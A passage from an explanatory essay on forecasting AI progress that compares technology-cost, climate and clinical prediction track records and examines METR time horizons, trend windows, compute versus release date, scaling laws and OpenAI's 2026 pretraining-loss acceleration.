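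Farmer and Lafond checked this against 6,391 forecasts of 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but were about twice as large, apparently because a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next, so the shocks aren't independent. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this, with a single value for all 53 technologies because each record was too short for a separate estimate. They chose the value to match the size of the errors, so the fit in size is partly built in. The model's match to how the errors grew over the twenty horizons is better evidence for it.

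The solar panel data had 33 yearly changes, a trend of −0.10 a year and a K of 0.15. If that trend continued from 2013 to 2030, the logarithm of the price would fall by 1.7, taking the price to less than a fifth of its 2013 value. The standard error of the forecast, with the correction, is about 1.0. The price in 2030 would exceed the 2013 price only if the forecast missed by more than about 1.65 standard errors, which has a probability of roughly 5%.

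The method doesn't need to consider silicon or subsidies, and it allows for some trend breaks because the 53 records contain several. It may still be too optimistic about a trend that could stop altogether. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had no statistically significant improvement over their whole record. One was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, and a forecaster at the start of that record could not have known to exclude it. Experts didn't foresee this either, and for several decades their forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, which is a reason to expect wide error bars for something that improves as fast as AI.

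### Climate projections

Climate models did well on the same kind of test that exchange-rate models failed. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, the oldest from 1970, with the temperatures observed after they were published.

A climate projection needs a physical model and a guess about future emissions. Climate scientists have no special skill at guessing emissions, which depend on economies and governments, so Hausfather and colleagues scored each projection in two ways. The first simply compares projected and actual warming over time. The second compares warming per unit of forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences add to the climate system. They fit a line to temperature against forcing, once for the projection and once for the observations,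 and multiply each slope by the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied warming per doubling = 3.7 watts per square metre × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

If the two results agree within their uncertainty, the physics passes the test, regardless of the emissions the projection assumed. The method assumes that warming is roughly proportional to forcing, which is not true when forcing changes abruptly or levels off.

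Ten of the 17 climate projections were consistent with observed warming over time, and 14 were consistent with observed warming per unit of forcing. The best-known is from the model that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988. The scenario they thought most plausible gave about 54% too much warming, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than actual forcing, mainly because it overestimated methane and halocarbons. Its warming per unit of forcing was consistent with observations.

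Correcting the inputs did not improve every score. Hausfather and colleagues calculated a skill score, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 both for warming over time and for warming per unit of forcing. Some of the 1970s projections had been right partly by luck. They assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to forcing at once, without the delay from a slowly warming ocean, which gave too much warming. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which gave too little. One 1970 projection scored 0.91 on warming over time but only 0.41 per unit of forcing. Adding the missing gases while keeping the instant response would probably have made that forecast worse, even though the gases are a real cause of warming.

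So a co-author's judgement, posted on the blog RealClimate (2019), that current models are probably right "for mostly the right reasons" fits the later projections better than some of the early ones. Still, the early projections were right about the most important thing, that the world would warm. In the 1970s scientists thought the world had been cooling for some decades, and extending that trend would have predicted more cooling. The modellers forecast warming because they knew from physics, independently of the temperature record, that carbon dioxide warms the planet. Many of their models were also very small, with little more than a path for carbon dioxide and an estimate of how strongly temperature responds to it.

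### The broken leg

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, and raised an obvious objection to formulas. Suppose a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the forecaster learns that he broke his leg this morning. The forecaster should ignore the formula, which could not have included broken legs because so few people in the data had one.

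Meehl accepted the argument in principle, but the evidence made him doubt how often it applies. He found about 20 studies in which clinicians and formulas had the same information, on questions such as whether a prisoner would stay out of jail on parole, and the clinicians never did better. In 1966 Jack Sawyer reviewed studies in which the clinicians had extra information, such as interviews. This ought to have helped them spot some broken legs, but there was still no evidence that they did better. In a 1996 preface, quoted in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 136 studies, of which at most 5% favoured the clinicians.

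Those studies mostly compare a person with a formula, but a forecaster who overrides a formula has seen its answer first. A 1984 study by Leli and Filskov tested that case. Their formula identified progressive brain damage correctly in 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians got 58% right on their own and 75% after seeing the formula's results, so they would have done better to copy it. Dawes, Meehl and David Faust concluded that people who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions to it.

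Overriding a computer's forecast does sometimes help. Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies where staff could adjust the computer's figure. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four. Large adjustments helped most, small ones often reduced accuracy, and upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones. Staff may have made large changes when they knew something definite, such as the loss of a customer, and small ones on a whim.

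In AI forecasting, a government order that stops a company's training runs would be a broken leg. The forecaster knows it happened, its effect is large and in an obvious direction, and past trends don't include it. A feeling that the field is running out of ideas has none of these features, however strong it is.

### How far AI resembles these fields

AI is closest to the technology costs in number of data points. Farmer and Lafond's records were often only 15 or 20 years long, and they got useful error bars by pooling many technologies. A forecaster of AI can borrow that approach, but not the one that won M5, because there aren't thousands of separate AI fields to learn from. Also, a kilowatt-hour is the same now as it was in 1980, but AI researchers have to keep building new tests, and some of what looks like noise or acceleration may come from the tests.

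The comparison with other fields is weaker on stability. AI capability has grown roughly exponentially for years, which favours a plain trend, but the recent break in pretraining loss was much sharper than an ordinary bad year for solar panels. AI systems also help develop later AI systems. The feedback for solar panels runs through production instead, since cheaper panels lead to more production, which may make them cheaper still. The exchange-rate models suggest that estimated effects can change under a new regime, so estimates of how researchers or compute affect AI progress may no longer hold if they were made before AI systems wrote most of the code.

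Climate modellers' main advantage over exchange-rate modellers was that they had known physical laws. The nearest thing in AI is the scaling law, which researchers can test in controlled experiments instead of waiting for more historical data, though it's a fitted curve and not a law of physics. The steps from loss to useful ability and from research effort to better algorithms are much less well understood. A structural model of AI progress is therefore a bit like a climate model when it predicts loss from compute, but more like a 1970s exchange-rate model in the other steps.

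The forecast's makers could find out which parts to trust by scoring it the way Hausfather and colleagues did, replacing its guesses about compute, spending and staff with the actual numbers. If the forecast then matches what happened, its structure was sound and only the inputs were wrong. But companies would first have to publish those numbers, and they mostly no longer do so for training compute.

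## Fitting a baseline trend to AI capability

The tests for adding a factor all measure it as a departure from a baseline trend, so a forecaster has to fit the baseline first. Two people with the same measurements can get very different slopes and may also disagree about what the measurements mean. METR's time horizon is a good series to practise on because METR publishes its data and many critics have reanalysed them.

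### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR first times people on tasks, which range from a three-second question about which of four files is a shell script, through a 56-minute job of converting data between formats, to an eight-hour job of making a trading program run 30 times faster. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that METR used such estimates for 29% of the 228 tasks in its enlarged suite.

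Each AI then attempts every task several times, usually six to eight. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and METR staff check suspicious passes for cheating. For each AI, METR fits a logistic curve:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in minutes, and the first logarithm is the natural one. A stronger AI has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50% the left side is zero, so log₂(t) equals α ÷ β, and

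time horizon = 2^(α ÷ β)

Suppose α is 3.54 and β is 0.6. The time horizon is then about an hour. The curve gives this AI a 77% chance on a 15-minute task, a 23% chance on a four-hour task, and an 80% chance on a 12-minute task. The 12-minute figure fits Kwa and colleagues' finding that horizons at 80% success are about a fifth as long as those at 50%.

The curve averages over tasks that take people equally long but may differ a lot in how hard they are for an AI. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR (2026) also counts about 80 families of similar tasks, with up to 20 tasks each. METR gives tasks in large families less weight so that one kind of puzzle doesn't dominate the fit.

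The last step is a regression of the logarithm of each horizon, h, on the AI's release date:

log₂(h) = a + b × release date

An increase of 1 in log₂(h) is one doubling of h, so b is the number of doublings a year and 12 ÷ b is the doubling time in months. If b is 1.7, the doubling time is about seven months. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the earlier steps don't use release dates, so the method doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially.

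### Twenty months of extrapolation

To extend the line by m months with a doubling time of d months, the forecaster multiplies the starting horizon, h₀:

h = h₀ × 2^(m ÷ d)

In March 2025 the horizon of the strongest public models was about one hour. The long-run doubling time was seven months, but Kwa and colleagues noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024, so a forecaster could reasonably have also tried four months. The table compares both forecasts with METR's later estimates, in hours.

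| Date | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (GPT-5) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 2.2 | 4.0 | about 5 |
| February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 3.0 | 6.7 | about 12 |
| November 2026 | 7.2 | 32 | up to 27, on new tasks |

The four-month line did much better throughout. But the last row compares two different measures, because Kinniment and colleagues got their 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Growth from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, if an AI would get the same horizon on either set. If the new tasks are harder for AI systems than old ones of the same length, and so halve the measured horizon, it would be 54 hours on the old set and the doubling time would be 3.5 months. If the new tasks are easier and double the horizon, the doubling time would be 5.3 months.

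Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that pace, one hour would have grown to 47 hours in 20 months, so either growth was slower at first or the new tasks do give lower readings. February's 12 hours and November's 27 imply a doubling time of almost eight months, but they can't establish a slowdown because the February estimate's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long and often had to guess how long they take people, as Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She wrote it after Opus 4.6 reached half of the 24 hours she had forecast for the end of the year.

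One way to handle a change of tasks is to run the same models on both sets. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it re-estimated the figures for models released since 2023 and kept the old figures for three earlier ones. The doubling time was 196 days before and after. That check does not cover November's tasks, which are much longer and more open-ended.

### Choosing the window

The slope depends on how far back the data goes. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Getting from one hour to a working month, which METR counts as 167 hours, takes about 7.4 doublings. Starting in March 2025, the three rates reach a month in mid-2029, late 2028 and late 2027. Changing only the starting date of the data,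 with no added factors, moves the forecast by a year and a half.

A long window has more data, but some of it may describe a pace that no longer holds. A short window follows the current pace but gives a less certain slope. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, cutting the record from sixteen yearly changes to four doubles the standard error of the slope, and the resulting forecast error grows with every year ahead. The short window is probably better for a forecast a few months out, but its extra uncertainty matters far more at five years. A forecaster who isn't sure which window to use can fit several and publish the range of forecasts.

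Data from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) give an extreme example of how much a trend can depend on its starting date. In Epoch AI's table of scores, five models without reasoning set new records between March 2023 and June 2024. A line fitted to all five, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rises by 2.3 points a year. Without GPT-4, the window starts in February 2024 and the line rises by 11.5 points a year. Extended to August 2025, the first line predicts a score of 131 and the second 143. GPT-5, released that month, scored 150.

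In the summer of 2024, forecasters would have had good reason to distrust the second line because it rests on four models released in under four months. The result also depends on GPT-4's score, and the 90% interval on that score was more than twice as wide as the rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### The 2024 trend break

AI progress sped up in 2024. According to Epoch AI, growth in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) became 90% faster in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon became 40% faster in October 2024. A 40% speed-up shortens a seven-month doubling time to five months.

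The usual explanation is reasoning models, which arrived with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. Since then, the record ECI score has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. To test the explanation, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, to each of four measures. It backtested every curve repeatedly, adding one observation each time. A pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best predicted the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The line for reasoning models starts with a one-off jump and then rises two to three times as fast as the other.

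A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a coding benchmark that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because companies have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at work under such limits. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a break in the trend.

"Reasoning models" is a label for several changes that came within a few months of each other. Companies also began to use much more compute for running models and for reinforcement learning, and the data can't separate the effects of these changes. The April date doesn't fit the label well either, because it is five months before the first reasoning model. Perhaps progress in ordinary models was already speeding up, as the four-model line above suggests. Or there may have been a sudden jump, and a fitted line that can bend but not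 jump may start climbing early to meet it.

### Could a forecaster have known?

Nobody could have found the pair of lines that fits best before reasoning models existed. Using only record-setting models, a forecaster could first have estimated the new slope in December 2024, when o1 became the second reasoning model to set a record on the ECI. The slope between o1-mini and o1 is 23 points a year, far above the 14 that Epoch AI later found. OpenAI had released o3 by April 2025, and the slope from o1 to o3 was 13. So a forecaster could have had roughly the right slope about seven months after the first reasoning model, though in practice it would have taken somewhat longer because Epoch AI hadn't built the index yet. In seven months, the time horizon doubles once at the old rate and nearly twice at the new one.

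In METR's March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic fits and found that the exponential fit was much the best. When they left out their shortest tasks, the growth rate for 2023–2025 was within 11% of the rate for 2019–2025. They mentioned a possible acceleration in 2024 but kept a doubling time of seven months as their headline estimate, which was a fair reading of data from 13 models.

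A forecaster who looked at causes might have seen the break coming. Greenblatt had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 fairly compelling because companies were scaling up reinforcement learning so much. He thought this might mean a time horizon of eight hours by August. The seven-month trend predicted 1.6 hours, and the actual figure was 2.3. Measured in doublings from one hour, the fast scenario predicted 3, the trend predicted 0.7, and the outcome was 1.2. The scenario was probably right that reinforcement learning would speed up progress, but it predicted a departure from trend almost five times as large as the real one. A correction more than twice the right size makes a forecast worse than no correction. A forecaster would have done better to ignore reinforcement learning for those five months, but ignoring it over the following fifteen months would have been a serious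 mistake.

The remaining option is to fit one trend to the long window and another to a recent one, forecast with both, and shift weight to the recent trend as new models fall on its line. If the pace changes again for some other reason, such as the AI-assisted research that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes, the forecaster will again be late to adjust, by about as much as before.

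### Errors in the human times

All of this takes METR's task lengths as given. In November 2026, the pseudonymous author ErnestScribbler reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating the human times as uncertain estimates. METR's averages leave out failed attempts and often come from only a few people, and METR used guesses for tasks where nobody succeeded.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, since a person giving up after three hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. People also fail for reasons unrelated to a task's length, which is an argument for leaving failures out. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

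If every human time is too short by the same factor, every log₂(h) is too low by the same amount, so the line shifts down but keeps its slope. But an error that grows with task length changes the slope. For instance, if METR's better professionals attempted the harder tasks, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would really be growing faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

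Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task is for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. An AI that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs little improvement to do 30-minute ones, but going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, is much harder. Their statistical model also predicted AI successes on held-out data better than METR's did.

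This casts more doubt on the early part of the line than on the recent part. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so its successors spent their first years in the range where horizons are easier to lengthen, which accounts for some of the growth then. Growth has since been faster in the harder range, which if anything makes the acceleration look more real. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

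### Does the scale mean anything?

Gregory Lewis, one of the critics Nguyen and Fithian cite, has a more basic objection, that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size. One degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown the same for a point on the ECI or an hour of time horizon. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If every minute represented the same amount of capability, that upgrade would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On the ECI, the upgrade was 5 points, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

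Lewis suspects that the trend in time horizons is exponential because the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. A schoolchild, for example, can do a times table in seconds but would need years of study to answer a doctoral exam question. If Lewis is right, linear gains in an AI's ability would appear as exponential gains in its time horizon. METR's data are consistent with this, since the share of tasks that AI completes rises by roughly 6 percentage points each time the horizon doubles.

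He also thinks that the 2024 break could be partly an artefact. METR's suite combines 66 single-step tasks of 30 seconds or less with a set of longer ones. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, a steadily improving series of models will seem to speed up as it passes from one set to the other. The ECI has a similar change in its mix of tasks, because many new reasoning benchmarks, which also separate models more sharply, appeared from 2024 onwards. Both measures would then show the break because they share a flaw. WeirdML, which has no such change, showed no break.

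Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive. A single seam should also change the trend's slope only once, but on Greenblatt's figures the doubling time fell in 2024 and again in 2025, when the leading models had long since passed the 30-second tasks.

The objection about units matters less for a forecast of the time horizon itself, which can be checked against the number METR will publish, whatever that number means. It matters more when a forecaster converts the horizon into something else, such as the share of a programmer's job that an AI can do, because the conversion could have almost any shape. For the same reason, "capability is growing exponentially" is a weaker claim than it sounds, while "the 50% horizon doubled in four months" can be checked.

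### Benchmark tasks and real work

Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own staff's work. At 80% success, the horizon implied by a model's benchmark scores was 33 times the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times Google's. The strongest model available on September 1, 2026 had an implied horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons were therefore roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

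METR had warned of a gap because its tasks are neatly specified. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, and has found that AI performance drops a lot when people judge the whole result rather than a program scoring it. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But success rates improved at a similar pace on messier and less messy tasks. How long a task takes also depends on who does it. On METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained it.

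If the gap between benchmark performance and real work stays the same size, it only delays the trend, so a forecaster could keep the slope and shift the dates. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time, so performance on real work in late 2026 would be roughly where the benchmark was in early 2025.

Naam lists three objections he has received. One is that converting his benchmark horizons from ECI scores, instead of taking them from METR's tests, adds error. Another is that Anthropic, which has released less data of this kind, may be far ahead of the other two.

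The third is that some real tasks are impossible, perhaps because the request lacks necessary information. This could matter a lot at 80% success. If β is 0.6, as in the earlier curve, and 19% of requests are impossible, the AI must succeed on about 99% of the others to reach 80% overall. The curve reaches 99% only for tasks about 32 times shorter than those at 80%, which would account for almost the whole gap with OpenAI. If 10% are impossible, the horizon shrinks only by a factor of about 2.2. At 50% success, even 19% would shrink it only by a factor of about 1.7, so comparing horizons at 50% would be a good way to test this explanation.

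Impossible tasks can't explain slower growth, though, because they shorten every model's horizon by the same ratio. Staff may hand harder work to better models, which would hold the measured horizon down. Or models may be improving more slowly on real work than on checkable tasks, in which case the gap will widen and shifting the dates by a fixed amount won't correct it. Naam's evidence of slower growth covers four months, about one doubling at METR's pace, so it has the same weakness as any other short window.

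METR's November tests support Naam's view, at least about the level of capability. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so this kind of judgement may well improve at a different rate, and a forecaster who cares about it needs a separate baseline.

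## Backtesting release date, training compute and scaling laws as predictors

The baselines in the previous section use only the release date, which doesn't cause progress by itself. Companies improve AI by training with more compute and better methods, so a forecaster might expect training compute, or a scaling law that estimates a model's prediction error from compute, to predict progress better. Researchers have directly compared compute with the release date as predictors. In November 2026, OpenAI published four years of its own training results, which provided an unplanned test of scaling laws.

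### Six routes from an input to a score

Pimpale and colleagues tried to predict the scores of 38 language models from a public leaderboard on six benchmarks. The benchmarks cover competition mathematics, graduate-level science, academic knowledge, following instructions, reasoning about long stories, and a mix of other hard tasks.

The direct route fits an S-shaped curve from the input (the date, or the logarithm of compute) to the score, because a score can't go below 0% or above 100%:

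score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × input + b))

Two of the routes are direct, one for each input. The other four use a straight line to predict a general measure of ability from the input, then an S-curve to predict the benchmark score from that measure. One general measure is the weighted mix of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. The other is a model's chess-style rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one.

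The aim is to predict the scores of frontier models, but there are few of them, so a curve fitted directly to their scores has little data behind it. In the two-step routes through general ability, only the straight line that predicts ability depends on frontier models. The S-curve that converts ability into scores can use all the models, assuming the conversion is the same for strong and weak ones.

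To backtest the routes, Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of nine or ten. They fitted each route on the oldest group to predict the second, then on the two oldest to predict the third, and finally on the three oldest to predict the fourth. This method is called an expanding window. They measured error as the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared miss. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so misses of 2, 4 and 12 percentage points give an error of 7.4 points, though their ordinary average is 6. An error of 0.082 means a typical miss of about 8 points.

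| Middle step | Error using release date | Error using training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct) | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Chatbot rating | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| General ability score | 0.082 | 0.105 |

Release date predicted better than compute in both two-step comparisons, and compute predicted slightly better in the direct one. The backtest also favoured compute because it used each later model's actual training compute.

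The margins are fairly weak evidence that the date predicts better than compute. Through the general ability score, compute's mean squared error is 1.6 times the date's. With a dozen independent test errors, the ratio would need to be about 2.7 to be statistically significant under an F-test. The chatbot route passes with a ratio of 4.3, but the errors are far from independent because the same few models appear on all six benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues scored the full routes only on frontier models and skipped any group that had none. Some test windows lasted only two months, so the backtest provides hardly any evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

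Another problem with the comparison is that the table's two columns may partly describe different models. In this paper, a model is on the date frontier if no earlier model scored higher, and on the compute frontier if no model trained with less compute scored higher. A small, efficient model released late can therefore be on the compute frontier but far from the date frontier.

### Why a date can stand in for two causes

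Because effective compute is a product, its logarithm is a sum:

log(effective compute) = log(training compute) + log(algorithmic gains)

If the logarithms of training compute and algorithmic efficiency both rise steadily, so does their sum, and a forecaster can use the release date in its place. Training compute for leading language models grows about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, according to Epoch AI. If better algorithms add another 0.5, the date tracks the combined 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, and the forecaster doesn't have to measure either part.

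A forecaster who uses compute alone has no direct measure of the other 0.5 orders of magnitude, which come from better algorithms. Compute and algorithms improved together in the past, so the gains from algorithms are included in the slope of the fitted line. The line therefore works for a new model whose compute has grown by the usual amount. But it predicts no improvement for a model with last year's compute and this year's methods, even though that model would have half an order of magnitude more effective compute.

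The date has the opposite weakness. A company may release a large model and a small one on the same day, and a forecaster with only the date has to give both the same score. Pimpale and colleagues separately tested how well each measure predicts benchmark scores through an S-curve for all models, not just those at the frontier. Compute did better, with an error of 0.102 against 0.146 for the date. So the date predicts scores well for the best model available at a given time, which is what most AI forecasts are about, but poorly for a model picked at random.

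Using training compute to predict AI progress also requires predicting how fast compute will grow. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that compute for large training runs doubles about every nine months, while Epoch AI's current figure for leading language models is 5.2 months. Over two years, the slower rate gives about 6 times the compute and the faster one about 25 times.

### Two forecasts made in 2025

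For their real forecast, Pimpale and colleagues used release date to predict chatbot rating, then used the rating to predict benchmark scores. This method came second in the backtest, but ratings were public for almost every frontier model. They predicted that by January 2026 the best systems would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that an AI has to fix. The best score at the end of 2025 was about 81%, from Claude Opus 4.5.

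The forecast was made ten months ahead and missed by 6 points, which is better than the method's typical backtest error of 9.5. A forecast of no change from 62%, the best public result the forecasters knew of for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have missed by 19 points. They also forecast 54% for AI systems with only a simple set of tools, but scoring that forecast would require running the newer models with the same tools.

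The direction of the forecast's error matters more than its size for deciding which factors to include. The forecast was too high, even though almost all the models behind it predated reasoning models and the method had no term for the extra compute that reasoning models use on each answer. Pimpale and colleagues listed this as an important limitation, and some of them thought it made the forecast too low. Raising the forecast to account for reasoning models would have made it less accurate, although those models did arrive and did speed up progress on other measures.

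One possible explanation is the benchmark's ceiling. The S-curve for SWE-bench tops out at 100%, but Ho and colleagues point out that benchmark scores can level off below that if some of the tasks are faulty. A ceiling of 90%, for example, would lower the forecast considerably. Whatever the cause, one benchmark is weak evidence against including reasoning models, and the time horizon shows the opposite pattern.

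Ho and colleagues provide a second forecast to check. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of ability, without using release dates or compute, and found that the frontier still rose in a straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year. They also fitted a conversion to METR's time horizon, in minutes:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an ability of 2.65. Extending the line to late November 2026 gives 3.36, which converts to about 41 hours, or 25 to 72 hours over the 95% range Ho and colleagues give for the slope. METR's estimate that month was up to 27 hours, on its new and harder tasks. The central forecast was two or three months of progress ahead of the outcome. Ho and colleagues call the method naive because it leaves out whatever drives the trend. A slowdown in one of those drivers could have ruined the forecast, but none did over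 these 15 months.

### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law puts the cause back in. The best-known version comes from a 2022 study at DeepMind by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained over 400 models and fitted this formula for the loss, L:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of adjustable weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. E is the lowest prediction error any model can reach, since text can't be predicted perfectly. The other letters are constants to estimate from the experiments. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger model and more text.

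Jared Kaplan and colleagues published an influential scaling law in 2020 that was wrong about how to divide compute between model size and training text. On their estimates, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times bigger and use only about twice the text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens with roughly as much compute. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the 2020 result on a training schedule that Kaplan's team had not adjusted to the length of each run, which made small models trained on a lot of text look worse than they were.

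For two years, a forecaster who trusted the published law would have overestimated the compute needed to reach a given loss. The formula was about right, but inaccurate constants inflated the estimate. Chinchilla's constants needed revising too. Epoch AI tried to replicate the fit and found inconsistencies in the data DeepMind had presented.

Scaling laws predict loss very well when the training recipe doesn't change. In OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), a curve fitted to much smaller models accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on code from the company's own codebase.

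Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponents α and β at about 0.34 and 0.28. With ten times the compute, the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D) each rise by a factor of 3.2, and the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by roughly 30%. If a model's loss is 0.5 above the floor, the first three tenfold increases in compute remove about 0.15, 0.10 and 0.07. Steady growth in compute therefore lowers the loss by less and less.

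### Why lower loss doesn't give a date

The formula doesn't show what a model can do at a given loss. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a 2023 forecast, tries to connect the two. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains it as a game in which a judge reads scientific text and has to decide whether a human scientist or an AI wrote it. The more text the judge needs to be 90% sure, the better the AI is. Epoch AI assumes that if the judge would need more text than a whole scientific paper contains, the AI is as good at the task as a scientist and could automate science and transform the economy.

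The loss's distance above its floor measures how much evidence each token gives a perfect judge. Going from even odds to 90% certainty means reaching odds of nine to one, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. If the loss is 0.01 above the floor, each token contributes about 0.01, so the judge needs about 220 tokens. Human judges are slower, so Epoch AI multiplies the token count by a "human slowdown factor". Epoch AI also has to choose how long the AI must keep fooling the judge.

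The forecast depends heavily on the slowdown factor, which nobody has measured. For a paper of 10,000 tokens, a slowdown of 10 means the AI has to fool a perfect judge for 1,000 tokens, while a slowdown of 50 means it has to do so for only 200. The loss can then be five times as far above the floor. Each tenfold increase in compute closes only 30% of the remaining distance, so the larger slowdown cuts the compute needed by about four and a half orders of magnitude. At 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, that is more than six years of growth in training compute.

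Epoch AI combined a range of guesses with projections of algorithms, spending and chip prices to estimate a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. According to Convergence Analysis, correcting the errors in the Chinchilla fit makes these dates earlier. Epoch AI treats its compute figure as an upper limit, because AI might transform science without first learning to imitate scientists perfectly. This was sensible, since reinforcement learning soon made models much more capable without making them better at predicting text.

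### The 2026 acceleration in pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining and argues that progress in training better predictors is the key to understanding the advances in AI (Pachocki, 2026). The measure is log-perplexity, another name for loss. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, its log-perplexity is the average of 0.69 and 1.39, or 1.04.

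The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unpublished sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham date the break in the trend to February 2026. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, the typical probability that a model gives the right token rises by about 2% a year in relative terms, and at the new rate of 0.156 it rises by about 17%. Their headline figure is that the new rate is seven times the old one, but other ways of fitting the lines give about four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary.

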